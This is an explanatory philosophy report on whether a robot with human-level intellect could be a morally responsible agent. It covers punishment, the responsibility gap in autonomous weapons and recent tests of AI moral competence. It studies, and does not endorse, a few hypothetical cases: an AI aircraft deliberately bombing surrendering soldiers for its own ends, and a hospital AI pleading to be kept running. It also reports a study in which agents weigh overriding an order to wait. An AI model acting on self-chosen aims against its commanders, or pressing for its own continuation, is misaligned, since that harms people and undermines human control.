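# Whether a robot with human-level intellect should be treated as a moral agent, as humans are

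## The question and the ideas it rests on

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and is morally responsible for what it does. Normal adult humans are moral agents, and dogs are usually thought not to be. Philosophers disagree about whether a human-level robot would be one. In this report, a human-level robot is one whose intellectual capacities equal those of a normal adult human, whether or not it feels anything. The answer bears on whether such a robot could be guilty of a crime and what people would owe it in return.

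The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raised the problem with an example from war. An aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender, and they pose no immediate threat. Sparrow stipulates that there is no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine acts with full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences, and it has reasons for the bombing. Perhaps guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps the aim is to frighten onlookers, test the weapons, or avenge robot "comrades" that the enemy destroyed. (Sparrow adds in a note that the machine need not represent its reasons in that form. They may be how an observer would interpret the result of a complex calculation.) None of these reasons justifies the killing, and a human pilot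 who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

Could the aircraft be guilty in the way that pilot would be? The question matters because it is doubtful that anyone else is to blame. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may make choices that nobody predicted. Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire, but if the machine really chose its own target, the officer did not control that choice. This could leave a responsibility gap, where a machine does serious harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow thinks it is wrong to fight with weapons that typically leave such a gap, because the least we owe an enemy is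 that someone should answer for the decision to kill. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, however, Vincent Müller (2020) points out that we do not assume somebody is responsible for every event, and suggests that the real issue may be how to distribute risk.

### Causing harm and being responsible for it

The aircraft clearly caused the deaths, but a storm can also cause deaths without being morally responsible for them. A being is morally responsible for what it did if it is fitting to blame or praise it for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples of causation without responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome without having the general powers that responsibility requires. An adult who has those powers may flip a switch and set off an explosion that there was no reason to expect, and blame seems out of place. The adult is the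 kind of being that can be morally responsible but has an excuse, while the doubt about the child is whether a child is that kind of being.

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share, though philosophers dispute the exact details. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, must know the possible consequences and be able to consider them, and must choose freely. The aircraft Sparrow describes meets the first two. Whether it meets the third is open to dispute, because somebody built and programmed it. Programming alone doesn't rule out responsibility for compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist in a world where earlier events fix every later one. They already accept that people can be responsible for acts fully determined by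 prior causes, so anyone who agrees with them must find some other difference between the pilot and the machine to hold only the pilot responsible.

Philosophers also distinguish moral agents from moral patients. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, one to which we owe something for its own sake. In *Agents versus recipients*, Haksar (1998) calls patients "recipients" and sets out the main disagreement about who they are. Utilitarians count every being that has feelings, while followers of Kant count only persons and condemn cruelty to animals because it may indirectly harm persons. On the utilitarian view, which on this point is close to what most people think, someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog. A dog that bites a toddler does harm but commits no offence, because it is not an agent. A baby is also a patient but not an agent, while a normal adult is both.

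Many moral patients are not moral agents. Haksar thinks all moral agents are patients, unless "moral agent" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations, and Müller reports that philosophers normally understand all agents to be patients as well. The weak sense is common in engineering, where an "artificial moral agent" may be only software that takes ethical considerations into account, and nobody need think such software blameworthy. A human-level robot is interesting because it might be an agent in the full sense without being a patient, able to weigh moral reasons as well as we can but impossible to hurt. Some philosophers reply that without feeling it would not be an agent at all. Sparrow calls a being that is fully both, responsible for its acts and owed the concern we owe humans, a "moral person".

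Children also show that agency comes in degrees, and Sparrow's closest human parallel to the robot weapon is the child soldier. A child soldier makes decisions, and the commander does not control them the way one controls a rifle. But the child does not fully understand the moral significance of killing and so is not responsible for it as an adult would be. Sparrow describes a range, without sharp boundaries at either end, in which a being is too independent for us to attribute its acts wholly to those who set it in motion but has too little moral understanding to be responsible itself. He expects robot weapons to enter this range and finds it hard to imagine them gaining enough moral understanding to move beyond it.

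### What punishment is for

People ordinarily link guilt with punishment, and much of the argument about robots involves punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) characterises it as an intentionally burdensome and condemnatory imposition by an authority on a supposed offender for a supposed crime. Taxes are burdensome but not condemnatory. Theorists class a parking ticket as a mere penalty because it may deter without expressing much condemnation. Whether punishment has to aim at suffering is disputed, so "burdensome" is the more cautious word. The choice matters for machines because Sparrow's doubts about punishing them rest on the assumption that the punished must suffer.

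To be punishable in the sense used here, a being must be able to undergo punishment and, having done wrong, must deserve it. These conditions can occur separately. An innocent woman in prison undergoes punishment she does not deserve, while a murderer who dies the night before the arrest deserved punishment but can no longer undergo it. Sparrow links the two conditions. He says that a person can still be guilty when we happen to be unable to punish them, but that calling a thing guilty would make no sense if we could not even imagine punishing it for what it did.

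What one would have to imagine depends on what punishment is for. Retributivists answer that wrongdoers deserve it. The stronger version of this view treats desert as itself a reason to punish, while the weaker version uses it only to rule out punishing the innocent or punishing anyone more than their crime warrants. It is harder to explain why a crime should make suffering deserved. One proposal is that criminals take an unfair advantage over everyone who accepts the law's restraints, and that punishment removes this advantage. Critics answer that this gets murder wrong, since murderers should be punished for what they did to their victims.

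Consequentialists instead justify punishment by its future effects. On their view, it reduces crime by deterring people, reforming them, or locking them up where they can do no harm, though some theorists deny that the last of these is a punitive aim. The familiar objection is that if only results counted, it would be right to punish a person known to be innocent whenever the results were good enough. In 1968, Hart proposed an influential compromise in which good effects justify having the institution of punishment, while principles of justice limit who may be punished and how severely.

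On another view, punishment is public condemnation addressed to the offender, the community, or both. Its defenders have to explain why the condemnation should take the form of prison when a judge could simply pronounce it. Duff answers that the hardship is a kind of secular penance, which keeps the offender's attention on the wrong and serves as an apology to those who suffered it. Others find it intrusive for a state to seek repentance.

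These purposes of punishment require very different things of the offender. Confinement requires no particular ability. Deterrence requires an offender that will change its conduct to avoid a threatened penalty, which a dog can do to some extent. A public verdict might matter to the victims' families even if the offender ignored it, but penance requires an offender who can understand the wrong and be sorry. One could therefore consistently believe that a robot could be deterred but could not do penance.

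Some philosophers have based their account of responsibility on the forward-looking purposes of reward and punishment. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is just asking whom to reward or punish to get the intended effect. A human-level robot that adjusted its behaviour to incentives would easily count as responsible on this account. R. Jay Wallace objects that the account leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a person for a wrong they have done. That attitude is the subject of the most influential modern essay on responsibility.

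### Resentment and its limits

P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, began from how much we mind what other people think of us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will feel real resentment only in the second case. Similarly, we feel gratitude toward someone who meant to benefit us, but hardly any toward someone whose plans happened to benefit us. Strawson called these feelings reactive attitudes. They also include moral indignation, which is something like resentment on another's behalf, and guilt, which we direct at ourselves. These attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill. On this view, holding people responsible means making that demand of them and being disposed to such feelings when they meet or flout it. Punishment is connected to these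 attitudes too, since wrongdoers who feel their guilt may accept it as their due.

Two kinds of plea can reduce resentment. Excuses, such as "She didn't know" or "He was pushed", show that a particular injury involved no ill will, but we still regard the person as someone of whom we can demand better. Other pleas, such as "He's only a child" or that someone is deranged or lacks all moral sense, are reasons to reduce or drop that demand. Later writers call these exemptions. We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward an exempt person, which means that we manage, treat or train them. We can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love for such a person, but Strawson writes that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". Parents compromise between this attitude and the one we take toward ordinary adults, and they move steadily away from the objective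 attitude as a young child grows up. Strawson remarks that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult.

In Sparrow's example, the aircraft has no excuse, because it was not mistaken, misinformed or malfunctioning. If it is not to blame, it must be exempt, meaning that a machine is not the sort of thing from which we can sensibly demand goodwill. People disagree about whether that is true of a machine as intelligent as a human.

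Strawson's approach also leaves open whether we resent wrongdoers because they are responsible, or whether being responsible consists in having a certain place in our practice of resenting and forgiving. This question matters more for robots than for people. Gary Watson reads Strawson in the second way. Critics object that any habits of blame a community had would then be correct. Wallace replies that facts about responsibility can depend on our practices even though those practices can be criticized as unfair. The two readings rarely lead to different conclusions about adult humans, but they could for a robot, because people might come to resent it sincerely even though it lacked whatever would make the resentment fair.

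### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Military writers already call some weapons autonomous, but their use of the word does not settle whether a robot should be treated as a moral agent. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's 2023 definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that picks out a tank for itself would qualify. The definition concerns only the operator's role, so a weapon can meet it whether or not it has any purposes.

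In philosophy, an autonomous agent acts from ends that are its own. Sparrow adds that a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends by reasoning from its own past experience. He concludes that when someone acts autonomously, we cannot hold anyone else responsible for the act, though he grants that this is too simple, since others may have helped or created the circumstances. His conclusion follows only if "autonomy" is meant in the philosophical sense. According to Müller, responsibility implies autonomy but not the reverse, so a system can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility. The surrendering-soldiers case is hard only because Sparrow assumes more than the Pentagon's definition requires.

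### How near the machines are

Late in 2026 AI systems exceed nearly all humans at some intellectual work and fall short of a competent employee at other work. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent matched or bettered a human professional's work on 2.5% of them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable. However, *How good are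 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work. In research tasks the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Even if the remaining gaps between robot and human intellect close, it would not follow that the robot is a moral agent. Most people could not follow a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and they are no less responsible for their conduct. Reasoning well does not guarantee responsibility either, if Strawson is right that we exempt people who wholly lack moral sense, since such people may reason perfectly well about everything else.

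Müller notes that Kantian ethics has tended to assume that more rational beings will better understand what is moral and be better able to act on it, whereas Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" treats intelligence and moral goodness as independent. If the Kantians are right, a robot with human-level intellect would already have much of what moral agency requires. If Bostrom is right, it could understand every step of the argument against killing prisoners and be no more inclined to spare them. It might still be a moral agent, though a wicked one, since plenty of humans also understand that argument and kill anyway. We could not tell from its intelligence alone whether it was wicked or exempt from moral judgment.

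## Sparrow's argument from goals to punishment, and why he stops short

Sparrow considers whether a human-level robot's exemption from blame may depend on whether anyone could punish it. He observes that most of us baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, and suggests that this is partly because we cannot imagine what would happen after a guilty verdict. Some people do not react this way, especially when the robot is very intelligent, and Sparrow makes a case for their view before explaining why he doubts it.

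Their case starts from goals. Sparrow expects any robot capable of intelligent behaviour to have internal states that work like desires, and something that moves it to pursue them (how far existing AI systems have goals is a separate, empirical question). For a robot with human-level intellect, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Such a robot would have goals and desires beyond the ones its military role requires.
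2. People could frustrate those goals and desires.
3. Frustrating them because of a crime would be a way of punishing the robot.

Sparrow's examples follow the usual scale of human penalties. If the robot earned wages and could spend them on its own projects, the army could dock its pay for minor offences. For more serious ones, it could imprison the robot by restraining it physically or through its program. Corporal punishment might mean damaging the robot, or sending electric shocks through the electrodes it uses to sense damage in combat. For war crimes, the army could destroy it.

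Sparrow doubts that any of this would really be punishment. It might satisfy a desire for revenge, but so might kicking a car that will not start. His reasons run as follows:

4. A being can be morally responsible for a crime only if we can at least imagine punishing it for that crime.
5. Nothing we do to an offender is punishment unless the offender suffers from it.
6. The suffering must move us as a human being's does, so that if the robot turned out to be innocent we would have seriously wronged it and would owe it recompense.
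7. It is hard to imagine a machine suffering in this way.

If this is right, it is hard to see how a machine could be morally responsible, however intelligent it was. Sparrow believes that machines will never meet these conditions, though he does not claim to have settled the matter. He thinks the same reasoning applies to rewards.

### Why intellect is not enough

The most demanding part of the argument is the kind of suffering it requires. Sparrow imagines a grieving relative of one of the victims asking whether the machine's punishment was sufficient. It would not answer the question to say that the machine's gears are grinding for lack of oil, or that it has been unable to log on and play chess in its spare time. One could call this "suffering", but only in inverted commas. Real punishment would have to put the robot in a state that someone could intelligibly pity. Sparrow also imagines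 that the army punishes one aircraft and then learns that another one nearby dropped the bomb. If nobody felt that they had wronged the first aircraft and owed it something, what they did to it was not punishment.

This is how the bar rises from intellect to moral personhood. On Sparrow's view nothing can be guilty unless it is also a moral patient, so a robot that weighed moral reasons as well as we do, but that nobody could hurt, would not be a moral agent at all. Sparrow says that even a machine with far more tactical knowledge than any human, able to make extremely complex battlefield decisions in a fraction of a second, would not qualify. (If a robot did qualify, its death in battle would matter as a human soldier's does, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.)

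In *Can machines be people?*, Sparrow (2012) gives a shorter argument linking guilt to personhood. If a machine is responsible for what it does, we must be able to punish it, and therefore able to wrong it by punishing it unjustly. The worst such injustice would be to execute an innocent machine. But if machines have no moral standing, destroying one does not wrong it, so no milder penalty could either. Sparrow concludes that only persons can be moral agents, and killing a "person" in this sense is at least as wrong as killing an ordinary adult human.

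That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Some people think killing a hen painlessly does it no wrong but tormenting it does. If they are right, a milder penalty could wrong a being even though destroying it would not. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that a guilty machine must have some moral standing. We can wrong a dog by beating it for something it did not do, and we may feel we should make it up to the dog, but few people think killing a dog is as bad as killing an adult human. To show that the machine must be a person, Sparrow needs his further claim that its suffering must move us as a human's does.

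Sparrow, in *The Turing Triage Test*, had already explained why he doubts that a machine's suffering could do this. He imagines a hospital that has lost most of its power in a fire, so a doctor can keep only one of two patients alive. Later the doctor must choose between the surviving patient and the hospital's diagnostic AI, which converses so well that people on the telephone take it for a human. The AI pleads for power, without which it will be permanently destroyed. Sparrow proposes that machines will be persons when this second choice is about as hard as the first. On a popular account, something is a person if it has certain mental capacities, such as self-consciousness, reasoning and having projects. On that account, a sufficiently advanced AI would pass the test, and might even have a better claim to the electricity than the patient. Sparrow thinks this result discredits the account.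 He holds instead that our concept of a person is tied to responses such as remorse, grief and sympathy, and that machines will not pass until they have bodies and faces about as expressive as ours.

This makes expression surprisingly important. If faces matter because they are our evidence of suffering, then a robot with a blank metal face might suffer terribly, and our failure to pity it would be a mistake. But Sparrow seems to want more than evidence. In *Killer Robots* he requires both internal states as complex as ours and the ability to express them in ways that establish their "moral reality". Two robots could then have identical internal states and commit identical crimes, yet only the one with the more expressive face would be guilty, which is hard to believe.

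### Whether making a robot worse off punishes it

A farmer who cages a wolf for killing sheep makes the wolf worse off, and the wolf may show distress, but it does not deserve to be caged. Likewise, an army that docks a robot's pay leaves it with less money, whether or not the robot knew that it was doing wrong or could have acted on that knowledge. So the argument from goals shows at most that a robot could undergo something like punishment, not that it could deserve it, and being punishable requires both.

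The same is true of suffering. Sparrow says that if we came to feel that such machines were appropriate targets of punishment, they could be responsible for their actions. But a target is appropriate only if it deserves the punishment, and pity does not establish that, since we also pity the wolf without thinking it deserves punishment. Suffering could at best be one of several requirements for guilt, and the robot would also have to understand what it had done.

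The effect of docking a robot's wages depends on why it wants the money. Suppose one robot values money only because it can buy better sensors for its mission. Docking its pay makes it a worse weapon, so the loss falls on the army, as it would if a general punished a tank by withholding fuel. If the army cancelled the mission, the robot would have no further use for the money. Another robot is saving up to build a telescope, which has nothing to do with the war and which nobody told it to build. Docking its pay sets back a goal that the robot has and the army does not. This looks much more like fining a soldier, which is why goals beyond the military role matter to the argument. Yet it would not satisfy Sparrow, who does not think we punish a machine by stopping it from playing chess, because he also requires that the machine suffer from the loss.

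Sparrow introduces this requirement as an assumption about the most plausible theories of punishment and defends it only in a note, where he says that retribution seems to require suffering and that deterrence seems to as well. He concedes that punishment aimed at educating and reforming offenders may not require it, depending on what it takes to motivate them to change.

*Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, argues that only retribution requires suffering. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off and reform it by reprogramming or retraining it. To show that deterrence doesn't require suffering either, the paper describes a robot that wants only to have its mission declared a success. The robot is ordered to clear a house of armed enemies and told that if it kills any unarmed person, the mission will be declared a failure with a probability of 90%. Killing a civilian would leave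 it with at most a 10% chance of success, so it will spare civilians as long as doing so gives it a better chance than that.

The example shows that a threat can change conduct without anyone suffering, so Sparrow is probably wrong about deterrence. It is less clear that the robot is being threatened with punishment. It faces something more like a trade-off, and it will accept the threatened loss whenever sparing civilians would set its goals back further. Its commanders can steer it this way because they set its goals, which makes it more like the robot that buys sensors than the one that wants a telescope. The paper concludes that retribution is not valuable enough to justify forbidding weapons that might save lives, but it does not claim that the robot would be guilty.

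Some of Sparrow's critics agree with him that punishment requires suffering. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that someone about to be whipped may get a mouth guard but not an anaesthetic, which would make the whipping pointless. They also consider the objection that courts punish companies, which feel nothing. They answer that fining a company works only because people with feelings lose money, whereas there is nobody inside the robot to feel the loss.

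Still, a hermit who is content in a prison cell has served the sentence. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) argue against punishing robots by citing Hart's definition of punishment, which requires pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". The word "normally" explains why the hermit's sentence counts, because most people would hate it. It is not obvious what the word means for robots, since there may be nothing that they normally find unpleasant. Losing the telescope might be enough if punishment only has to be burdensome, but not if the offender must feel the burden, in which case it matters a great deal whether the robot feels anything.

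### Between a tool and an agent

It matters to Sparrow that he can't find a machine we could punish, because he has already ruled out holding the commander responsible, or the programmers unless they were negligent. One could object that an autonomous weapon sometimes misses, just as an artillery shell does, and that the officer who used it should answer for it. Sparrow replies that if autonomy were merely a kind of unpredictability, then the more autonomous a weapon was, the less an army could rely on it to hit the intended targets. But armies want smart weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than ordinary ones. He concludes that an autonomous weapon must really choose what it does, so that its orders influence its actions but do not determine them. He admits that the sense in which it "could" do otherwise is somewhat mysterious.

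An army could punish the officer for the machine's choice. Someone would then answer to the enemy for the deaths, but the army would be treating its own officer unjustly. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical for the foreseeable future, though he allows that any war will include some accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible.

Sparrow uses child soldiers as evidence of a middle zone between tools and full agents. He adds that commanders lack control over these children because the children can decide for themselves, not because they are unreliable. Sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child might still choose not to kill. And because children do not fully grasp what is wrong with killing, they cannot understand the connection between their crime and a punishment for it. Sparrow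 says that in practice we try to abolish the middle zone by treating everyone as if they were on one side or the other, and that children show why this is not always convincing.

The comparison with child soldiers works less well for a human-level robot. Child soldiers can suffer, and their suffering moves us as much as anyone's, but they lack understanding. The robot in Sparrow's argument about punishment may understand perfectly well what it did, but it cannot suffer. Child soldiers therefore help show that there is a middle zone, but not that a robot with an adult's understanding would be in it. Sparrow can put such a robot there only by relying on his claim that a responsible being must be able to suffer.

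### Replies that do without a guilty robot

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) replies to Sparrow that future military robots could themselves be blameworthy. Others, including Simpson and Müller in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that it does not matter if they are not. Simpson and Müller begin by rejecting what Sparrow says about child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, led by Joseph Kony, abducted children in central Africa and made them kill. Simpson and Müller see no gap in responsibility here, because Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible. Giving a child a weapon is at least negligent, like letting a learner drive alone, and it is no defence that the learner was nearly competent. They think the same holds for whoever sends out a robot that is nearly a moral agent. They accept that there are real gaps in other cases, such as the murder of the toddler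 James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. Assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for that death.

Simpson and Müller also argue that some deaths caused by robots could be nobody's fault, and that this would not be a reason to ban the robots. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge and kills the people on it, nobody is to blame, because the resources needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere. A robot weapon could similarly have a permitted rate of error, such as one civilian killed for every hundred combatants attacked.

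The obvious objection is that civilians have not agreed to this risk and that it is unfair to protect one country's soldiers by endangering another country's civilians. Simpson and Müller answer that an army may use robots only if a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed is then lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows.

They explain why this is fair with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 of them can be expected to die. The government could halve everyone's risk, reducing the expected deaths to 20. Or it could reduce them to 11 by almost eliminating the risk for 19 million people while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Many people think the second option would be wrong even though fewer would die, because it sacrifices the million for everyone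 else. Suppose instead that the government could eliminate the risk for ten million people and halve it for the other ten million. Only 10 deaths would be expected, and although some people would gain more than others, nobody would be worse off. Simpson and Müller think that robots meeting their conditions would be like this. The soldiers who stay at home would gain most, and the enemy's civilians would also be safer.

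This is a good answer to someone who thinks that every death in war must be somebody's fault, but it does not cover a human-level robot that bombs prisoners on purpose. Simpson and Müller attribute blameless malfunctions to machines at a low level of autonomy, and they tentatively suggest that a machine leaves that level when it can choose its own ends. The robot with the telescope can do that, and if it chooses to kill prisoners, it has not malfunctioned.

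Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for whatever is done in war. In their 2015 paper they propose that a person of high rank, such as a president or general, should accept responsibility in advance for anything the robots do, which they call a "blank check". Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, much as a ship's captain takes the blame for what the crew does. The arrangement might make leaders more careful. If nobody would accept it, nobody should deploy the robots.

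Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. But Champagne and Tonkens report in their later paper that he also objects to the blank check, because we cannot fittingly blame someone who is not at fault, whatever they have declared. They reply that the general has some connection to the killing, because the robot would never have been switched on if the general had not vouched for it. It is not obvious, though, that this connection amounts to fault. If switching the robot on was reckless, the general is to blame for recklessness, whether or not they signed anything. If the decision was careful and reasonable, having signed may oblige the general to resign or pay compensation, but it is hard to see how it could make the general deserve the punishment for a massacre.

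Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, thinks that no new arrangement is needed, because commanders already answer for more than they control. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Under the standard named after him, commanders are responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew. Sparrow complains that this is unfair to officers, and Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness". Schieman also challenges the idea that nobody else can be responsible for a truly autonomous act. Soldiers kill for the ends of a political community and not simply for their own, so on that strict view no soldier has ever acted autonomously.

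Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, planned and carried out the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames Green's superiors for leaving him in a position to do it, but does not think this makes Green any less guilty. One person's blame for a killing does not reduce another's. So even if a general were rightly held responsible for the bombing of the prisoners, it would still be an open question whether the aircraft was guilty as well.

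## The view that the right mental capacities are enough

Sparrow thinks a machine that cannot suffer cannot be guilty. Other philosophers think guilt depends on what the machine can do, above all on whether it can understand the reasons against killing prisoners and act on them. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) gives one of the most detailed defences of this view. Semler imagines a team that wants to build a robot that is a moral agent but cannot give it phenomenal consciousness, meaning experiences that feel like something to the one who has them. The robot would feel no pain or pleasure, but it could still store, recall and reason from information.

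Semler asks whether a being without feelings could have each of four capacities that moral agency plausibly requires: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

### The four capacities

A moral agent must act, not merely move. On the standard philosophical account, a movement is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these states often involve no feeling. Someone who takes a passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, and Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure cannot be the desire. This reply doesn't address the pleasure of anticipation, which comes before the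 desire is satisfied. But on a popular rival account, a desire is whatever state combines with beliefs to produce action, and a robot could have such a state.

Toddlers act intentionally but are not moral agents, and Semler explains this by saying that they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Having a concept takes more than using a word correctly in familiar sentences. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts must also be able to tell moral rules from mere conventions.

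The concept of pain is the hardest case for Semler, because it is important to morality and closely tied to experience. Semler points out that when we think about other people's pain, we already use a concept of pain that doesn't consist in feeling it. A robot could know that people try to avoid pain, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what they do. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that a blind person with a device for detecting colours would still miss something about red, just as a being without moral emotions would miss something about wrongness. Semler answers that the blind person still has the concept of red and can learn which colours people find calming.

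Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose the shorter of two routes home would involve injuring a bystander. A responsive person notices the injury, treats it as a reason against going that way, and can take the longer route because of it. They would also have chosen differently if the reasons had been different. People often notice suffering by feeling for the sufferer, but they can also learn of it from a written report, and Semler thinks getting the information is what matters.

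Moral understanding requires more than following moral rules, since someone could follow them perfectly without knowing why they are right. Semler tests for it with six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills listed in 2009. All six concern the link between a moral conclusion and the reasons for it, and none seems to require feeling.

### Applying them to the bombing

On the standard account, Sparrow's aircraft bombed the surrendering soldiers intentionally only if it has beliefs and desires. The bombing looks intentional because the aircraft has a reason for it, but Sparrow allows that this reason may be only an observer's interpretation. If so, it is unclear whether the aircraft has any beliefs or desires. Semler's argument therefore applies only if the aircraft really has them.

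One could test whether a robot has moral concepts by asking it whether bombing prisoners would be all right if the army repealed the rule against it. If an army abolished saluting, failing to salute would not be wrong. A robot that thought the same about bombing prisoners would have the concept of a regulation but not of a moral wrong.

The aircraft knew that the soldiers had surrendered, but it is harder to tell whether it treated this as a reason to spare them. The bombing alone doesn't rule this out, because human murderers also override reasons that they recognise. One would have to look at what it does in other cases. If it spares prisoners when friendly troops are nearby to guard them, and bombs them only when guarding them would delay an attack, then it seems to give their surrender some weight, though far too little. (It might, however, be sparing them only to save bombs.) If it bombs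 every column it finds, whether or not the soldiers have surrendered, there is no sign that it can respond to this reason at all.

Applied to this case, Hills's test asks whether the robot can do the following:

- follow someone else's explanation of why the bombing was wrong;
- explain this in its own words;
- conclude that the bombing was wrong from the fact that the soldiers had surrendered and posed no threat;
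- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as shooting sailors who are swimming away from a sunken ship;
- give the right reason when told that the bombing was wrong;
- give the right reason when told that shooting the sailors was wrong.

A human-level robot could presumably do all of this, unless it was blind to morality in particular, as some intelligent people may be. Semler's argument implies that if the robot also had the other three capacities, it was morally responsible for the bombing, and nothing in Sparrow's description excuses it. It would be guilty even if nobody could make it suffer. Semler accepts that some ways of treating such a being would be pointless, such as praising it to make it happy, but thinks it could still deserve the praise.

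Semler describes a similar case involving a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. The zombie has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no reason not to hold it responsible. However, no known being has moral understanding without feeling, so Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. Carissa Véliz thinks that an agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain, and Semler answers that nobody has explained why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough.

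### What current AI models can do

Researchers have tested AI language models for some of these capacities. The experiments mostly test moral competence, which is only the ability to recognise and weigh moral considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating such models as human, distinguishes this competence from moral agency.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice what is morally important. Earlier tests often used ready-made dilemmas that made the relevant facts obvious. When the researchers hid those facts among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than humans at finding them.

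Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points that a good answer should cover. Leading models had covered only about 60–75% of these points when they answered freely. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the lists, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were too specific by the benchmark's rules. After AI models rewrote these points, the average score of 13 models on the original task rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

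The experiment tests moral concepts and the first two parts of reasons-responsiveness, noticing a consideration and treating it as a reason. The results suggest that models can identify which considerations usually matter, but the test may be too easy to show much more. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, captured 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rewritten criteria are also more general, so more answers should meet them. Listing the reasons against an act is also different from refraining from it, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge this by limiting their conclusion to explicit analysis of structured dilemmas.

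Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether models adjust what they do. Nine models acted as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has orders to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. In another, the model must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings with the same facts, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each version 100 times.

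The models did respond to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost a trivial fee, but only 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 pairings of a model with a dilemma, raising the stakes either moved the decision fairly consistently in one direction or made no real difference. But rewording alone also changed how often a model took a given action, by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma.

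This counts against moral understanding as well as reasons-responsiveness. Hills's test requires someone to carry a conclusion over to a similar case, and no case is more similar than the same one in different words. Wording affects human choices too, and the experiment included no human comparison, so it doesn't show that models do worse than people. Libert and colleagues suggest that a model may have a stable policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no underlying policy. The difference matters for blame, because a model with a stable policy has something like a commitment that it sometimes fails to act on, while a model without one has no commitment to criticise.

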